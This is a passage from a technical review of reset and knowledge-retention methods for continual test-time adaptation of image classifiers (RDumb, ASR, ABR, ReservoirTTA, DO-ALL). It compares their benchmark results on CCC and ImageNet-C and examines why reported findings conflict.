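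The flat range may differ for other methods. Lim and colleagues tested fixed intervals in a version of ROID with several additions, including a penalty that pulls weights towards averages of their earlier values. On CCC, this version averaged 35.9% with resets every 20,000 steps but only 7.7% with resets every 1,000. ROID without these additions averaged 34.5% with ordinary full resets, so frequent resets probably interfered with the additions.

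### Drops in accuracy after each reset

Sójka and colleagues object that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, whereas a reliable method should perform steadily. The drops are visible in the recurring stream that Lim and colleagues used to measure how much accuracy resetting loses. One visit to all four corruptions took about 312 steps, so the first reset came early in the fourth visit. ETA's accuracy with resets was 36.2% on the third visit, 30.9% on the fourth, 35.2% on the fifth and 36.2% on the sixth. On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy.

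RDumb's average results already include these drops, so the objection about steadiness doesn't undermine the comparison with EATA. How much steadiness matters depends on the use. If the road camera classified one vehicle per second, a cycle would last almost 18 hours, and the model would spend about the first three and a half hours recovering. That might be acceptable for counting traffic over a month but not for steering a car.

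A reset also can't lower accuracy below that of the unadapted network on the same images. For a ResNet-50, this minimum includes the gain from re-measuring batch statistics, which a vision transformer doesn't get.

Sójka and colleagues propose a frozen teacher as a steadier alternative that doesn't require choosing a reset interval. With batches of 64, their best version averaged 50.4% over five long streams, compared with 53.3% for RDumb.

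### Does choosing the interval require labelled data?

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* that Press and colleagues tuned RDumb's reset interval on a related validation set. They argue that relying on such data makes RDumb less realistic, and that each adaptation method would need its own interval.

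Press and colleagues used labels to tune the reset interval, but they tuned it only once and kept the same interval for all three levels of CCC, for ImageNet-3DCC and for the other eight networks. The interval also worked on images without artificial corruption. On long streams with batches of 64, Sójka and colleagues measured accuracies of 47.5% for RDumb on ImageNet-R and 59.0% on DomainNet-126, against 36.2% and 54.7% for the source model. EATA also has a setting to tune, its penalty strength, but tuning it on the held-out corruptions made EATA worse on CCC.

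An irregular stream doesn't necessarily require a new reset interval. When Lim and colleagues randomized how long each corruption in CCC lasted, resetting at fixed intervals still raised ETA's accuracy from 43.2% to 47.4% on CCC-Easy and from 1.8% to 11.9% on CCC-Hard.

A change of batch size is more likely to cause trouble. With batches of 10, Sójka and colleagues measured 28.1% for RDumb on CCC and 29.7% for EATA, whereas RDumb had been slightly ahead with batches of 64. They reduced the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. If they kept the interval at 1,000 steps, the weights could move only about as far between resets as in 156 steps of the usual size, so RDumb would have reset the model before it reached its peak at around 200 steps. A longer interval might then have worked better.

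### Resetting other adaptation methods

Wang and colleagues also tested resets on RPL (robust pseudo-labelling), which combines a teacher with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. They picked four reset times at random (3,200, 16,000, 64,000 and 128,000) and found no long-term improvement over RPL without resets. They conclude that a reset has to come at a suitable moment.

It is unclear how closely this test resembles RDumb. The paper describes the four numbers as reset times, which suggests isolated resets, but later cites the test as evidence that a badly chosen *interval* can do harm. A single reset probably wouldn't help for long, because the model can drift away from θ0 again in the same way. If the numbers are intervals counted in images, 64,000 matches RDumb's interval, and the result is more of a challenge to RDumb.

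Even then, it would fit the explanation for RDumb's success, which requires a method that improves quickly and declines slowly. RPL may not be such a method. In the 2023 tests, its accuracy without resets was only 2.7% on CCC-Medium, and its learning rate was 20 times ETA's, although the two losses differ too much to compare the rates directly. If RPL deteriorates within a few hundred steps, resetting every 1,000 steps is too late. Resetting can work for RPL in principle, since Wang and colleagues also report a run in which it did better with resets timed by an adaptive rule than with none.

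Lim and colleagues provide broader evidence by adding full resets at fixed intervals to five methods and measuring accuracy on CCC with a ResNet-50. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy without resets, then with them.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2 → 49.5 | 19.0 → 39.4 | 0.3 → 9.8 |
| EATA | 49.5 → 50.0 | 39.2 → 39.9 | 0.8 → 11.1 |
| CMF | 49.3 → 49.0 | 40.6 → 39.9 | 0.9 → 15.0 |
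| ROID | 49.9 → 49.7 | 40.5 → 40.1 | 12.5 → 15.4 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 → 36.8 | 22.6 → 22.4 | 6.0 → 5.8 |

The resets rescued every method that had collapsed on CCC-Hard. For methods that were already stable, they worsened results by at most 0.7 points and sometimes improved them. PeTTA did not improve, probably because its safeguards already kept it close to the source model.

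## Can the model choose when and how much to reset?

RDumb's fixed schedule can reset the model while it is performing well. On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with accuracy over the ten after. About 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, while the others raised it by an average of 4.32 points. The average loss is larger than RDumb's overall accuracy of 9.77%, so the harmful resets must have come when the model was doing unusually well.

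Across good and bad resets, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 points over the first ten batches after a reset. But ten batches are too few to show the benefit of resetting, since ETA without resets averaged only 0.3% accuracy on these streams. After a harmful reset, the model needed an average of 214 batches to match its best recent accuracy. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of all steps. That would be true if every reset did harm. If 40% do, the share is about 9%.

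Several newer methods try to reduce this cost by resetting only when something looks wrong, or by restoring only part of the model.

### ASR's reset rule

The method that Lim and colleagues propose, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for signs that the model is predicting fewer classes. It can be added to ETA, ROID and other methods. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Average the raw scores over all images in the batch, and turn the averages into probabilities p with the softmax function.
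2. Compute the *prediction concentration* C_t = Σ_c p_c log p_c. This is entropy with the sign reversed. With K classes, it ranges from −log K for an even spread to 0 for a single class.
3. Compare C_t with C̄, a running average of earlier values.
4. If C_t is not above C̄, leave the weights alone and update the average: C̄ ← μ C̄ + (1 − μ) C_t.
5. If C_t is above C̄, restore the layers nearest the output to their source values. The share of layers to restore is r = 0.5 + 20 (C_t − C̄), up to a maximum of 1. Then put C̄ back to its starting value, −log(0.5 K).

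For example, suppose a batch has two images, with scores for car, bus and truck of (6, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The average scores are (3, 1, 0), which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and a concentration of −0.52. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 0.55, 0.39 and 0.05, and a concentration of −0.85. Averaging the scores gives the confident image more influence. Lim and colleagues prefer this because confident predictions drive collapse. When they averaged probabilities, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.69%.

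With 1,000 classes, an even spread has a concentration of −6.91, and C̄ starts at −6.21. If C̄ has fallen to −6.80 when a batch arrives with a C_t of −6.79, the excess is 0.01, so r is 0.7 and ASR restores the last 14 layers of a 20-layer network. ASR restores all 20 layers if the excess is 0.025 or more.

ASR starts resetting at the output because earlier work found that damage from wrong labels begins in the last layers. SAR also treats these layers as the most sensitive, but it does not adapt them at all.

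The value of μ depends on how often the adapted model and the source model agree. If they agree on 10% of images, μ is 0.985, and the gap between C̄ and a steady C_t halves about every 46 steps. If they agree on only 2%, μ is 0.997 and the gap takes about 230 steps to halve. ASR therefore tends to wait longer between resets when the images are very different from the training data. It also has a penalty that helps the model recover useful earlier weights after a reset.

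### Does the trigger detect collapse?

Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between prediction concentration and accuracy for ETA on CCC-Hard. This is presumably the absolute value, since accuracy should fall as concentration rises. It dropped only to 0.77 when they left out the largest 10% of scores, so a few extreme values don't explain it. But ETA collapses almost completely on CCC-Hard, so the correlation shows that a collapsed model has concentrated predictions and is weaker evidence that an excess of 0.01 is an early warning.

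The rule has no safety margin, so it will also reset healthy models. Between resets, C̄ can only fall, because it changes only when C_t is at or below it. Once C̄ reaches the usual level of C_t, an ordinary fluctuation is enough to trigger a reset.

These false alarms seem to help. In one run of ROID on concatenated ImageNet-C, Lim and colleagues varied the threshold. To identify false alarms, they checked each reset on a batch with evenly distributed labels, where concentrated predictions must come from the model and not from the data. A lower threshold caused more false alarms but gave better accuracy. They argue that a batch with concentrated predictions produces a biased update whether or not the model has collapsed, so it is better to interrupt the update.

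Delaying resets until the signal was clearer lowered accuracy. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream, ETA with ASR averaged 36.9%. When the researchers delayed each reset until the excess was above 0.01, the average fell to 28.3%, below the 35.9% for ETA without any resets. Some of this loss may come from ASR's penalty, which after a delay pulls the model towards weights that include more accumulated errors.

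About 38% of ASR's resets lowered accuracy, almost the same share as for RDumb, so by this measure ASR is hardly better at choosing when to reset. But its harmful resets lowered accuracy by 2.50 points on average, compared with 11.55 for RDumb, and recovery took 32 batches instead of 214. The damage is probably smaller because ASR often resets only part of the network.

### Which parts of ASR matter

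Lim and colleagues changed one part of ASR at a time to separate these effects. The table shows ROID's accuracy (%) with a ResNet-50, from one run per CCC level.

| Version | CCC-Hard | Average of three levels |
|---|---|---|
| ROID without resets | 11.8 | 33.9 |
| Full ASR | 21.4 | 38.3 |
| Reset every 20,000 steps | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| Always restore all layers | 16.0 | 35.4 |
| Always restore the last 50% | 20.8 | 37.9 |
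| Always restore the last 20% | 16.8 | 35.4 |
| No recovery of earlier weights | 20.2 | 37.8 |

Using the trigger to time resets gained about 2.5 points over the best fixed interval tested, so the trigger helps despite its false alarms. Restoring only part of the network added about as much. Adjusting the size of that part to the excess added just 0.4 points, so an engineer could always restore the last half of the layers and lose very little.

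The reset rule without ASR's other additions averaged 37.3%, compared with 34.5% for full resets every 1,000 steps and 32.4% for DA-TTA, a 2024 method that resets when the data look very different from the source data.

### Results and costs

The next table gives average accuracy over all 27 CCC runs, in percent.

| Method | No resets | Fixed resets | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | |
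| ETA | 20.9 | 32.9 | 36.7 |
| EATA | 29.8 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| ROID | 34.3 | 35.1 | 38.8 |
| CMF | 30.3 | 34.6 | 38.0 |
| PeTTA | 21.8 | 21.7 | 23.4 |
| **Vision transformer** | | | |
| ETA | 26.7 | 44.6 | 45.6 |
| ROID | 42.5 | 46.0 | 47.7 |

ASR beat fixed resets in every row, though by less on the vision transformer. Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the previous best method on CCC-Hard. That improvement is relative. Accuracy rose 6.8 points, from 15.4% with fixed resets to 22.2% with ASR. On CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, ASR beat fixed resets by 1.7 and 2.8 points.

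The gain also held when corruptions lasted for random lengths of time. In one such run of CCC-Hard, ROID's accuracy was 21.6% with ASR and 16.0% with fixed resets. But with ViT-Tiny, a very small transformer, ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard was 0.10% whether it used ASR, fixed resets or no resets.

Adding ASR to ROID increased the time to process a batch of 64 images by 60%, from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds. Part of the extra time is spent comparing the model's predictions with the source model's. ASR uses negligible extra memory.

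ASR also has more settings than RDumb. Lim and colleagues tuned them on 5% of a CCC-Hard stream with the same speed and order of corruptions as one of the nine test runs at that level. They used the same values for all data sets, and small changes made little difference. But the vision transformer needed different values. Its C̄ starts at 0.69, higher than C_t can ever be, and its formula for r uses a factor of 0.1 instead of 20. So ASR still needs tuning, which was one of the objections to RDumb.

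### ABR: changes in predicted labels

Adaptive-and-Balanced Re-initialization (ABR), which Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, watches for instability instead of concentration. It runs the current model and the previous version on the same images and looks for *label flips*, images whose predicted class has changed. Each flip counts as

c_t (c_t − c_{t−1})

where c_t is the current model's confidence and c_{t−1} is the previous model's. If an image changes from "bus" to "car" as the probability of "car" rises from 0.40 to 0.50, it adds 0.05. ABR sums these values and smooths the result over time to get LF_t.

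A reset follows when LF_t has risen quickly from its lowest value so far, LF_min. If that minimum occurred n steps ago, the condition amounts to

LF_t − LF_min > 0.000002 × √n

Even after 10,000 steps, a rise of 0.0002 would be enough to trigger the rule. A single flip like the one above causes a far larger rise, so the rule would fire almost constantly unless the sum were rescaled, which Wang and colleagues presumably do.

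ABR then mixes the source weights with the current ones:

θ ← λ θ0 + (1 − λ) θ, where λ = LF_t / (LF_t + LF_min)

If LF_t is three times its minimum, λ is 0.75. Since LF_t can't be below its minimum, λ is always at least 0.5, so every reset takes the model at least halfway back to the source weights.

In a test with RPL, resetting just after a rise in label flips preserved accuracy better than resetting earlier or later. On the full benchmarks, ABR did better than RDumb throughout:

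| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | Concatenated ImageNet-3DCC | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 46.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |
| ABR | 47.5 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 12.7 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the new trigger, because ABR builds on EATA, which includes an anchoring penalty that RDumb lacks. Wang and colleagues also don't test the timing and the mixing separately on these benchmarks. The penalty alone probably doesn't explain the gain on CCC-Medium, because EATA with fixed resets reached only 39.9% in tests by Lim and colleagues, although they used different code.

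### RDumb++: unusual entropy or predictions

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, keeps RDumb's loss but replaces the timer with a statistical test. One version tracks the mean m and standard deviation s of the predictions' recent entropy H, and resets the model when

|H − m| / s > 2.5

Another version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current prediction p is from a reference prediction q based on the model's past behaviour:

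Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The KL version can detect a change in which classes the model predicts even if the model's confidence stays the same. Either version can restore the source weights completely (a full reset) or move the model halfway back to them (a soft reset).

Mishra ran these versions on CCC-Medium, using a million images per run instead of the usual 7.5 million. The columns give the number of images at each point of a transition, so the corruption changes fastest in the first column.

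| Method | 1,000 images | 2,000 images | 5,000 images | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Entropy, full reset | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| KL, full reset | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| Entropy, soft reset | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| KL, soft reset | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

The full-reset versions gained 2.6 and 2.1 points on average, mostly on the fastest streams. The table doesn't support the gain of 3 to 5 points claimed in the paper's conclusion. Soft resets did no better than RDumb on average. This is consistent with ASR's gain from partial resets, because a soft reset leaves half of the accumulated error in every layer, while ASR removes all of it from the layers it restores.

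Mishra tried three limits, and 2.5 worked best. If the entropy values followed a bell curve, about one in 80 would exceed this limit by chance. The test can also miss a slow decline, because the mean and standard deviation drift along with the model, so each new value looks normal. Runs of a million images are less likely to reveal this weakness than full CCC runs.

### Earlier and finer-grained rules

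SAR's reset rule from 2023 waits for much stronger evidence. Niu and colleagues keep a moving average of the entropy of the images that SAR learns from:

e ← 0.9 e + 0.1 H

The method restores the source weights when the entropy e falls below 0.2. A prediction that gives one class 95% probability and another 5% has about this entropy. The rule therefore detects extreme confidence, which usually appears only after class collapse.

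The rule rarely fired in their tests. With one image per batch, it made a difference only for a vision transformer, where it raised accuracy on frost from 40.9% to 50.7%. Adding it to Tent on streams sorted by class raised average accuracy from 47.3% to 52.3% with the vision transformer and from 22.0% to 26.1% with a ResNet-50, still below the source model's 30.6%. By the time the rule fires, the model may already have mislabelled many images.

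When Lim and colleagues added SAR's reset rule to ROID, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell from 11.8% to 5.3%. A rule that resets too late should at worst leave ROID's result unchanged, so late timing doesn't explain the drop.

EBaR, a method for images that arrive one at a time, gives every adjustable parameter its own clock. As Ma and Qiao (2025), in *EBaR*, describe it, the clock advances at each image by

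1 + 100 × |change| / (|old value| + |new value|)

and the parameter resets when its clock reaches 8,000. A parameter that never moves resets after 8,000 images, an eighth of RDumb's cycle. One that changes by 1% at every image gains about 1.5 per image and resets after roughly 5,300. The rule assumes that parameters which move a lot are sensitive to changing conditions, but they could also be the ones learning something useful.

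EBaR is also meant to leave slow-moving parameters further from their source values after a reset. With the published settings, however, a reset keeps at most 1% of any parameter's adapted value, so every reset is nearly full. This makes it hard to explain why the feature raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 42.7% to 44.3% in Ma and Qiao's experiments.

On CCC-Easy, EBaR averaged 50.6% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 41.3% for RDumb, which learned from a moving window of 32 images. EBaR also stores images in two small buffers and uses different losses for certain and uncertain ones. On ImageNet-C, the buffers and losses alone raised accuracy from 39.6% to 45.2%, and adding the clocks raised it to 47.6%.

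### When the classes really are skewed

A model that labels most vehicles "bus" may have collapsed, or the camera may be outside a bus depot. The reset triggers differ in how reliably they distinguish these two cases.

ASR is the most directly exposed to class skew, because it measures the spread of predictions. Under its update rule, C̄ rises only when a reset returns it to its starting value. This contradicts Lim and colleagues' argument that C̄ rises along with a real skew, so that only a further increase triggers a reset. ASR can still tolerate moderate skew, because it averages the scores over each batch before measuring their spread. Suppose each image's top class scores 15 points above all the others. If ten of the 1,000 classes share a batch equally, C_t is −6.88, barely above the −6.91 for an even spread. If one class supplies half the batch and the other images all belong to different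 classes, C_t is about −3.1. That is far above the starting value of −6.21, so ASR would restore every layer after every batch for as long as the skew lasted, which would prevent collapse but also most adaptation.

In their tests on correlated streams, which are balanced overall, ASR raised ROID's accuracy from 48.3% to 49.1%, while fixed resets lowered it to 47.7%.

A steady skew in the mix of classes shouldn't trigger ABR, because ABR compares two versions of the model on the same images. A sudden change in the mix might trigger it, if the change altered many of the model's predictions. ABR may also fail to detect a collapse if it misses the initial rise in label flips, because a model that labels every image a car no longer changes its predictions.

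The KL version of RDumb++ is likely to trigger a reset when a skew begins, then stop triggering resets as its reference shifts to match the skew. Mishra says both of the method's signals may be unreliable under severe class imbalance.

SAR's reset rule depends on the confidence of individual predictions, so a long run of buses wouldn't trigger it if the model were only moderately sure of each one. A run of clear, easy photographs could trigger it, even if the classes were perfectly balanced. EBaR's clocks don't use the predictions, so class skew can affect them only by changing the size of the updates.

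## What does the model forget, and can it keep what is useful?

Partial resets do less harm than full ones, probably because they leave some learned weights in place. How useful those weights are depends on what the model has learned and lost during adaptation. It can perform worse on the kind of data it was trained on or in conditions it has already adapted to, or it can lose *plasticity*, the ability to adapt to new conditions.

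All of these losses can occur without collapse. Suppose the road camera's source model gets 95% of vehicles right on clear days and 70% in fog. After a week of fog, the adapted model might get 80% right in fog but only 85% on clear days, and nobody would notice the drop until the fog lifts. A model that once reached 75% at night might get only 68% when night returns, still above the source model's 60%. In its first snow, it might improve by 5 points, while a fresh copy of the source model would have improved by 15.

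### Forgetting what the source model knew

The paper that introduced EATA measured this loss by testing adapted models on clean ImageNet images. Clean accuracy matters if the original conditions are likely to return, but it matters less for a camera that will never operate in them again.

Sójka and colleagues instead use the negative flip rate, the share of images in the test stream that the source model gets right and the adapted model gets wrong. The adapted model's accuracy equals the source model's accuracy, minus this rate, plus the share of images that only the adapted model gets right. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, CoTTA averaged 52.8% accuracy and the source model 18.0%. If CoTTA had lost 5 points of that 18.0%, it would have needed 39.8 points of newly correct answers to reach 52.8%. Large gains in newly correct answers can therefore hide a rising negative flip rate, as happened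 with CoTTA.

Sójka and colleagues tracked the rate for AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL. It rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers, but when the teachers were frozen, the average over the four methods showed no upward trend on any benchmark.

The negative flip rate can never exceed the source model's accuracy, and it does not count anything the model learns during adaptation and then forgets. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream used by Lim and colleagues, the source model classifies only 3.1% of images correctly. RoTTA's accuracy there rose from 12.5% on the first visit to 21.9% on the seventh, then fell to 13.0% by the twentieth. It lost almost all of its improvement since the first visit, though it was still four times as accurate as the source model. The negative flip rate could have captured at most 3.1 points of that nine-point fall.

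When the same conditions came back, EATA also lost accuracy without collapsing. It was 79.8% accurate on a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, but averaged 61.6% over 20 passes.

### Losing the ability to adapt

A rough test of plasticity compares a model that has adapted for a long time with one recently reset to the source weights. On CCC-Easy, resets raised ETA's accuracy by about six points even though ETA had not collapsed, so recently reset copies adapted better. Resets made almost no difference to ROID, so it showed no sign of lost plasticity. The test can't distinguish lost plasticity from a poor starting point, because a model may still be able to learn but have to undo accumulated errors first.

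A possible warning sign is a loss of variety in the model's features. To measure this, Sójka and colleagues chose 150 images spread evenly over a stream's domains and extracted their features after every 50 batches. They arranged the features in a matrix and computed its singular values σ_i, which show how much the features vary along different directions. The *effective rank* is

exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

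Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9. A lower effective rank means the features of different images lie along fewer directions, so the final layer has less information for telling classes apart.

With batches of 64, the four methods with averaged teachers collapsed in six cases on the repeated streams. The effective rank fell by roughly half in four of those cases: CoTTA and PETAL on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA on ImageNet-C, and CoTTA on DomainNet-126. It declined only slightly in the other two. In one of these, AdaContrast on ImageNet-R averaged 26.5% accuracy against the source model's 36.2%, so a model can fail badly while its features stay fairly diverse. Sójka and colleagues didn't test whether a model with a low effective rank learns new conditions more slowly, so the connection between effective rank and plasticity remains a plausible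 guess.

### What a full reset gives back and takes away

A full reset returns the weights to θ0, which restores the source model's accuracy on clean images and its ability to adapt, but also erases everything the model has learned about fog or darkness. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (Niloy, 2024) reports that earlier work had shown the benefits of resetting when the domain changes, but relied on outside information about when that happens.

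On the recurring ImageNet-C stream, ETA therefore had to relearn familiar conditions after each reset. Resets could harm slower methods more. CoTTA improved from 18.8% on the first visit to 37.2% on the last, and it needed seven visits, or more than 2,000 steps, to pass 35%. A full reset every 1,000 steps would keep interrupting that improvement, although some of the improvement may come from memorising the repeated images.

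### Recovering earlier weights after a reset

ASR tries to recover some of what a reset erases by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ_i F̄_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

Here θ̄_i is a long-term average of weight i, and F̄_i is an average of its Fisher information, which estimates the weight's importance. EATA's penalty has the same form but pulls weights towards their source values, whereas ASR pulls them towards values they had during earlier adaptation. The strength λ is 5φ², where φ is the share of images on which the adapted and source models disagree, so λ is 1.25 if they disagree on half the images and about 4 on 90%.

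ASR builds the long-term averages in two stages. Between resets, it keeps a short-term average in which every step counts equally. At each reset, it adds this to the long-term average with a weight of 10% and starts a new short-term average. An average that favoured recent steps would give the most influence to the model weights just before a reset, which are the most likely to be damaged.

As published, the procedure starts the long-term averages at zero. The average θ̄ would then be only a tenth of the typical weight after the first reset and about 65% of it after ten, so the penalty would at first pull weights towards values that are much too small. The importance values also start small, which weakens this early pull.

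Lim and colleagues tested the penalty on the recurring ImageNet-C stream. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | Average of 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| ROID with full resets every 1,000 steps | 35.6 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| ROID with ASR, no recovery penalty | 35.4 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 41.0 |
| ROID with ASR | 35.7 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 41.6 |

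The penalty adds only 0.6 points on average, while the rest of ASR adds 3.0. But the penalty's benefit is larger late in the stream, reaching 1.8 points on the last visit. With ETA, it raised accuracy on the last visit from 36.3% to 39.1%.

Lim and colleagues also compared the model's accuracy on each corruption with its earlier best on it. On the tenth visit, ETA with full ASR averaged 0.6 points above its earlier best, but without the penalty it averaged 1.9 points below. The penalty requires storing four extra numbers for each adjustable weight, which adds less than 1% to the size of a ResNet-50.

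### The risk of storing damaged weights

A store of earlier weights can preserve mistakes as well as useful changes. Lim and colleagues' delayed resets test this risk, because a longer delay lets more damaged weights into the averages. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the recurring stream. The margin is how far the collapse signal had to rise above the usual threshold before a reset:

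| Version | ETA | ROID |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 35.9 | 38.0 |
| ASR with immediate resets | 36.9 | 41.6 |
| ASR, margin of 0.001 | 36.3 | 40.9 |
| ASR, margin of 0.01 | 28.3 | 38.1 |

With immediate resets, ETA's accuracy rose from 28.7% on the first visit to 39.1% on the last, but with the larger margin it stayed at about 28%. ROID lost nearly all of its gain from ASR but did no worse than without resets, perhaps because its constant pull towards θ0 limits the damage before each reset.

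Lim and colleagues conclude that weights close to a reset are corrupted and that reusing them makes adaptation worse. The test supports this, but resetting later also leaves the damaged model running for longer. Repeating the test without the recovery penalty would show how much of the harm comes from the stored weights.

### A separate model for each condition

Instead of averaging what it learns in different conditions, a system can keep a separate adapted model for each. Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *ReservoirTTA*, propose a method that does this in four steps for each batch:

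1. Pass the images through the early layers of a frozen network, VGG-19, and record how much each channel varies. These values describe the style of the batch, such as its texture and contrast.
2. Compare this style with the centres of the style groups found so far. If it is far from all of them, start a new group, with a copy of whichever stored model gives the most confident and varied predictions on the batch.
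3. Update only the model that best matches the batch, using ETA, ROID or another method.
4. Predict with a weighted average of the stored models' weights, in which models with closer styles count for more.

For example, if the scaled distances to the "fog" and "night" groups are 1 and 3, the fog model gets a weight of 0.88 and the night model 0.12. When fog returns after a month of clear weather, the system can reuse the fog model as it was when the last fog ended.

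The method stores only the adjustable weights and caps the number of models. For a ResNet-50, 20 models would take up about 4% of the space the network does. With a method such as CoTTA, which trains every weight, they would take up 20 times the space. According to the *ReservoirTTA* presentation, the method adds about 30% to the computation.

Vray and colleagues support their approach by analyzing how weights spread out during adaptation. If each update adds independent noise, the variance of the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. Mixing in the source weights limits this growth. At 1% per step, the variance never exceeds what about 49 steps would produce without mixing. But a single model can still fail when the best weights for the next domain are too far from its current ones, so the approach keeps several models.

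The analysis assumes that the weights move towards the right solution on average, with errors only adding noise. Confirmation bias violates this assumption because repeated wrong pseudo-labels push the weights in a consistent direction. Keeping several models divides the updates among them, so each may take longer to collapse, but it doesn't remove the bias. If a model collapses while adapting to fog, it will still be collapsed the next time it is used in fog.

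This fits the results on CCC. Lim and colleagues found that adding ReservoirTTA to ETA raised accuracy on CCC-Easy from 43.2% to 48.9%, but on CCC-Hard the two together reached only 1.2%, slightly below the source model's 1.3%. Adding ReservoirTTA to ROID, which has its own anchoring, raised accuracy on CCC-Hard from 12.5% to 13.7%.

Vray and colleagues report large improvements from ReservoirTTA on recurring streams. On Lim and colleagues' version, however, adding it to ROID lowered average accuracy from 38.0% to 36.8%. Accuracy with ReservoirTTA was 31.5% on the first visit and 37.1% on the last, lower than with ROID alone both times. Three of the four corruptions in this stream are kinds of noise, so one model can probably learn something from each that helps with the others, while separate models would each have to learn it.

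Routing can also go wrong. Vray and colleagues note that zoom blur and defocus blur have nearly identical styles, so they may share a model even if they need different changes. The method also computes only one style per batch, so mixed batches are a problem here too. But the routing uses a separate frozen network, so errors in the adapting models can't affect it.

### A small substitute for the training data

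In *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to preserve source knowledge instead. Before deployment, their method, DO-ALL, condenses the training set into a few synthetic images per class, designed so that a network trained on them learns much of what it would learn from the full set. It stores each image with the source model's prediction and features for that image.

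During adaptation, DO-ALL matches each test image with the synthetic image whose features are most similar. It trains the model to keep the source model's prediction on the synthetic image, to change its predictions smoothly on blends of the two images, and to keep the two images' features aligned. It also estimates whether the latest update made the model worse on the synthetic images, and moves the groups of weights that seem responsible up to 5% of the way back to θ0.

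With ten synthetic images per class, DO-ALL lowered ROID's error on the ImageNet-C sequence from 54.5% to 53.6%. The training losses accounted for 0.5 points of this reduction and the pull towards θ0 for the other 0.4. On CCC-Hard, DO-ALL raised ROID's accuracy from 13.2% to 15.5%, but the gains on the two easier levels were only 0.4 points. These experiments measure accuracy on corrupted images, so they don't show directly how much clean-image accuracy the method preserves.

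The ten images per class take up 1.55 GB, about 15 times as much as a ResNet-50 stored at standard precision. With one image per class, ROID had nearly the same error (53.7%), so a much smaller store may be enough. Developers need the training data to make these images, but don't have to distribute it with the model.

Mistakes made after deployment can affect ASR's averages and ReservoirTTA's models, but not the synthetic images. DO-ALL can still match those images to test images poorly, because it compares the adapting model's features with stored features from the source model, and the two may drift apart. When Jang and colleagues deliberately paired each test image with the least similar synthetic image, RMT's error was 61.9%, compared with 57.4% with correct matching and 59.8% without DO-ALL.

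## Do elaborate methods beat a simple reset?

Several papers report that a more elaborate method beats RDumb, but other researchers who ran the same methods have sometimes found the opposite. The results conflict most for PeTTA, which updates its teacher more slowly as the model drifts from its starting point.

### PeTTA and RDumb on CCC

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on streams at the medium level of CCC. Dashes mark methods that a group didn't report there.

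| Method | Press and colleagues, 2023 | Hoang and colleagues | Lim and colleagues, 2026 | Sójka and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.3 | 17 | 16.9 | 16.8 |
| RDumb | 38.9 | 25 | 39.4 | 37.0 |
| PeTTA | – | 36 | 22.6 | 13.4 |
| EATA | 35.4 | – | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| ETA | 1.1 | – | 19.0 | – |

Hoang and colleagues found PeTTA 11 points ahead of RDumb, while the two groups that later ran both methods found it 17 and 24 points behind. Batch size can't explain the disagreement, because all four groups used batches of 64. Correlated labels can't explain it either, because Hoang and colleagues' CCC stream had well-mixed classes, although most of their other tests used correlated streams.

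The PeTTA paper's version of RDumb reset RoTTA instead of ETA, and did so every 1,000 *images*, whereas Press and colleagues reset the model every 1,000 *steps*, or 64,000 images. The PeTTA paper's appendix confirms the shorter interval and says that it follows the RDumb paper's notation. That notation is easy to misread, because Press and colleagues define the method for a stream of single images with a reset at "every T-th step", and only their description of the experiments makes clear that a step is a batch of 64.

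A reset every 1,000 images gives the model about 16 batches to adapt. ETA needed about 200 steps to reach its peak on the held-out corruptions, so 16 would hardly be enough even for a fast method, and RoTTA is slow. RoTTA also updates its normalisation statistics gradually. If each batch contributes 5%, the rate listed for PeTTA, and a reset also restores the source statistics, the source statistics still have about two thirds of the weight on average between resets. This may be why the RoTTA version reached only 25%, less than the 27% to 28% that other groups measured for batch statistics alone.

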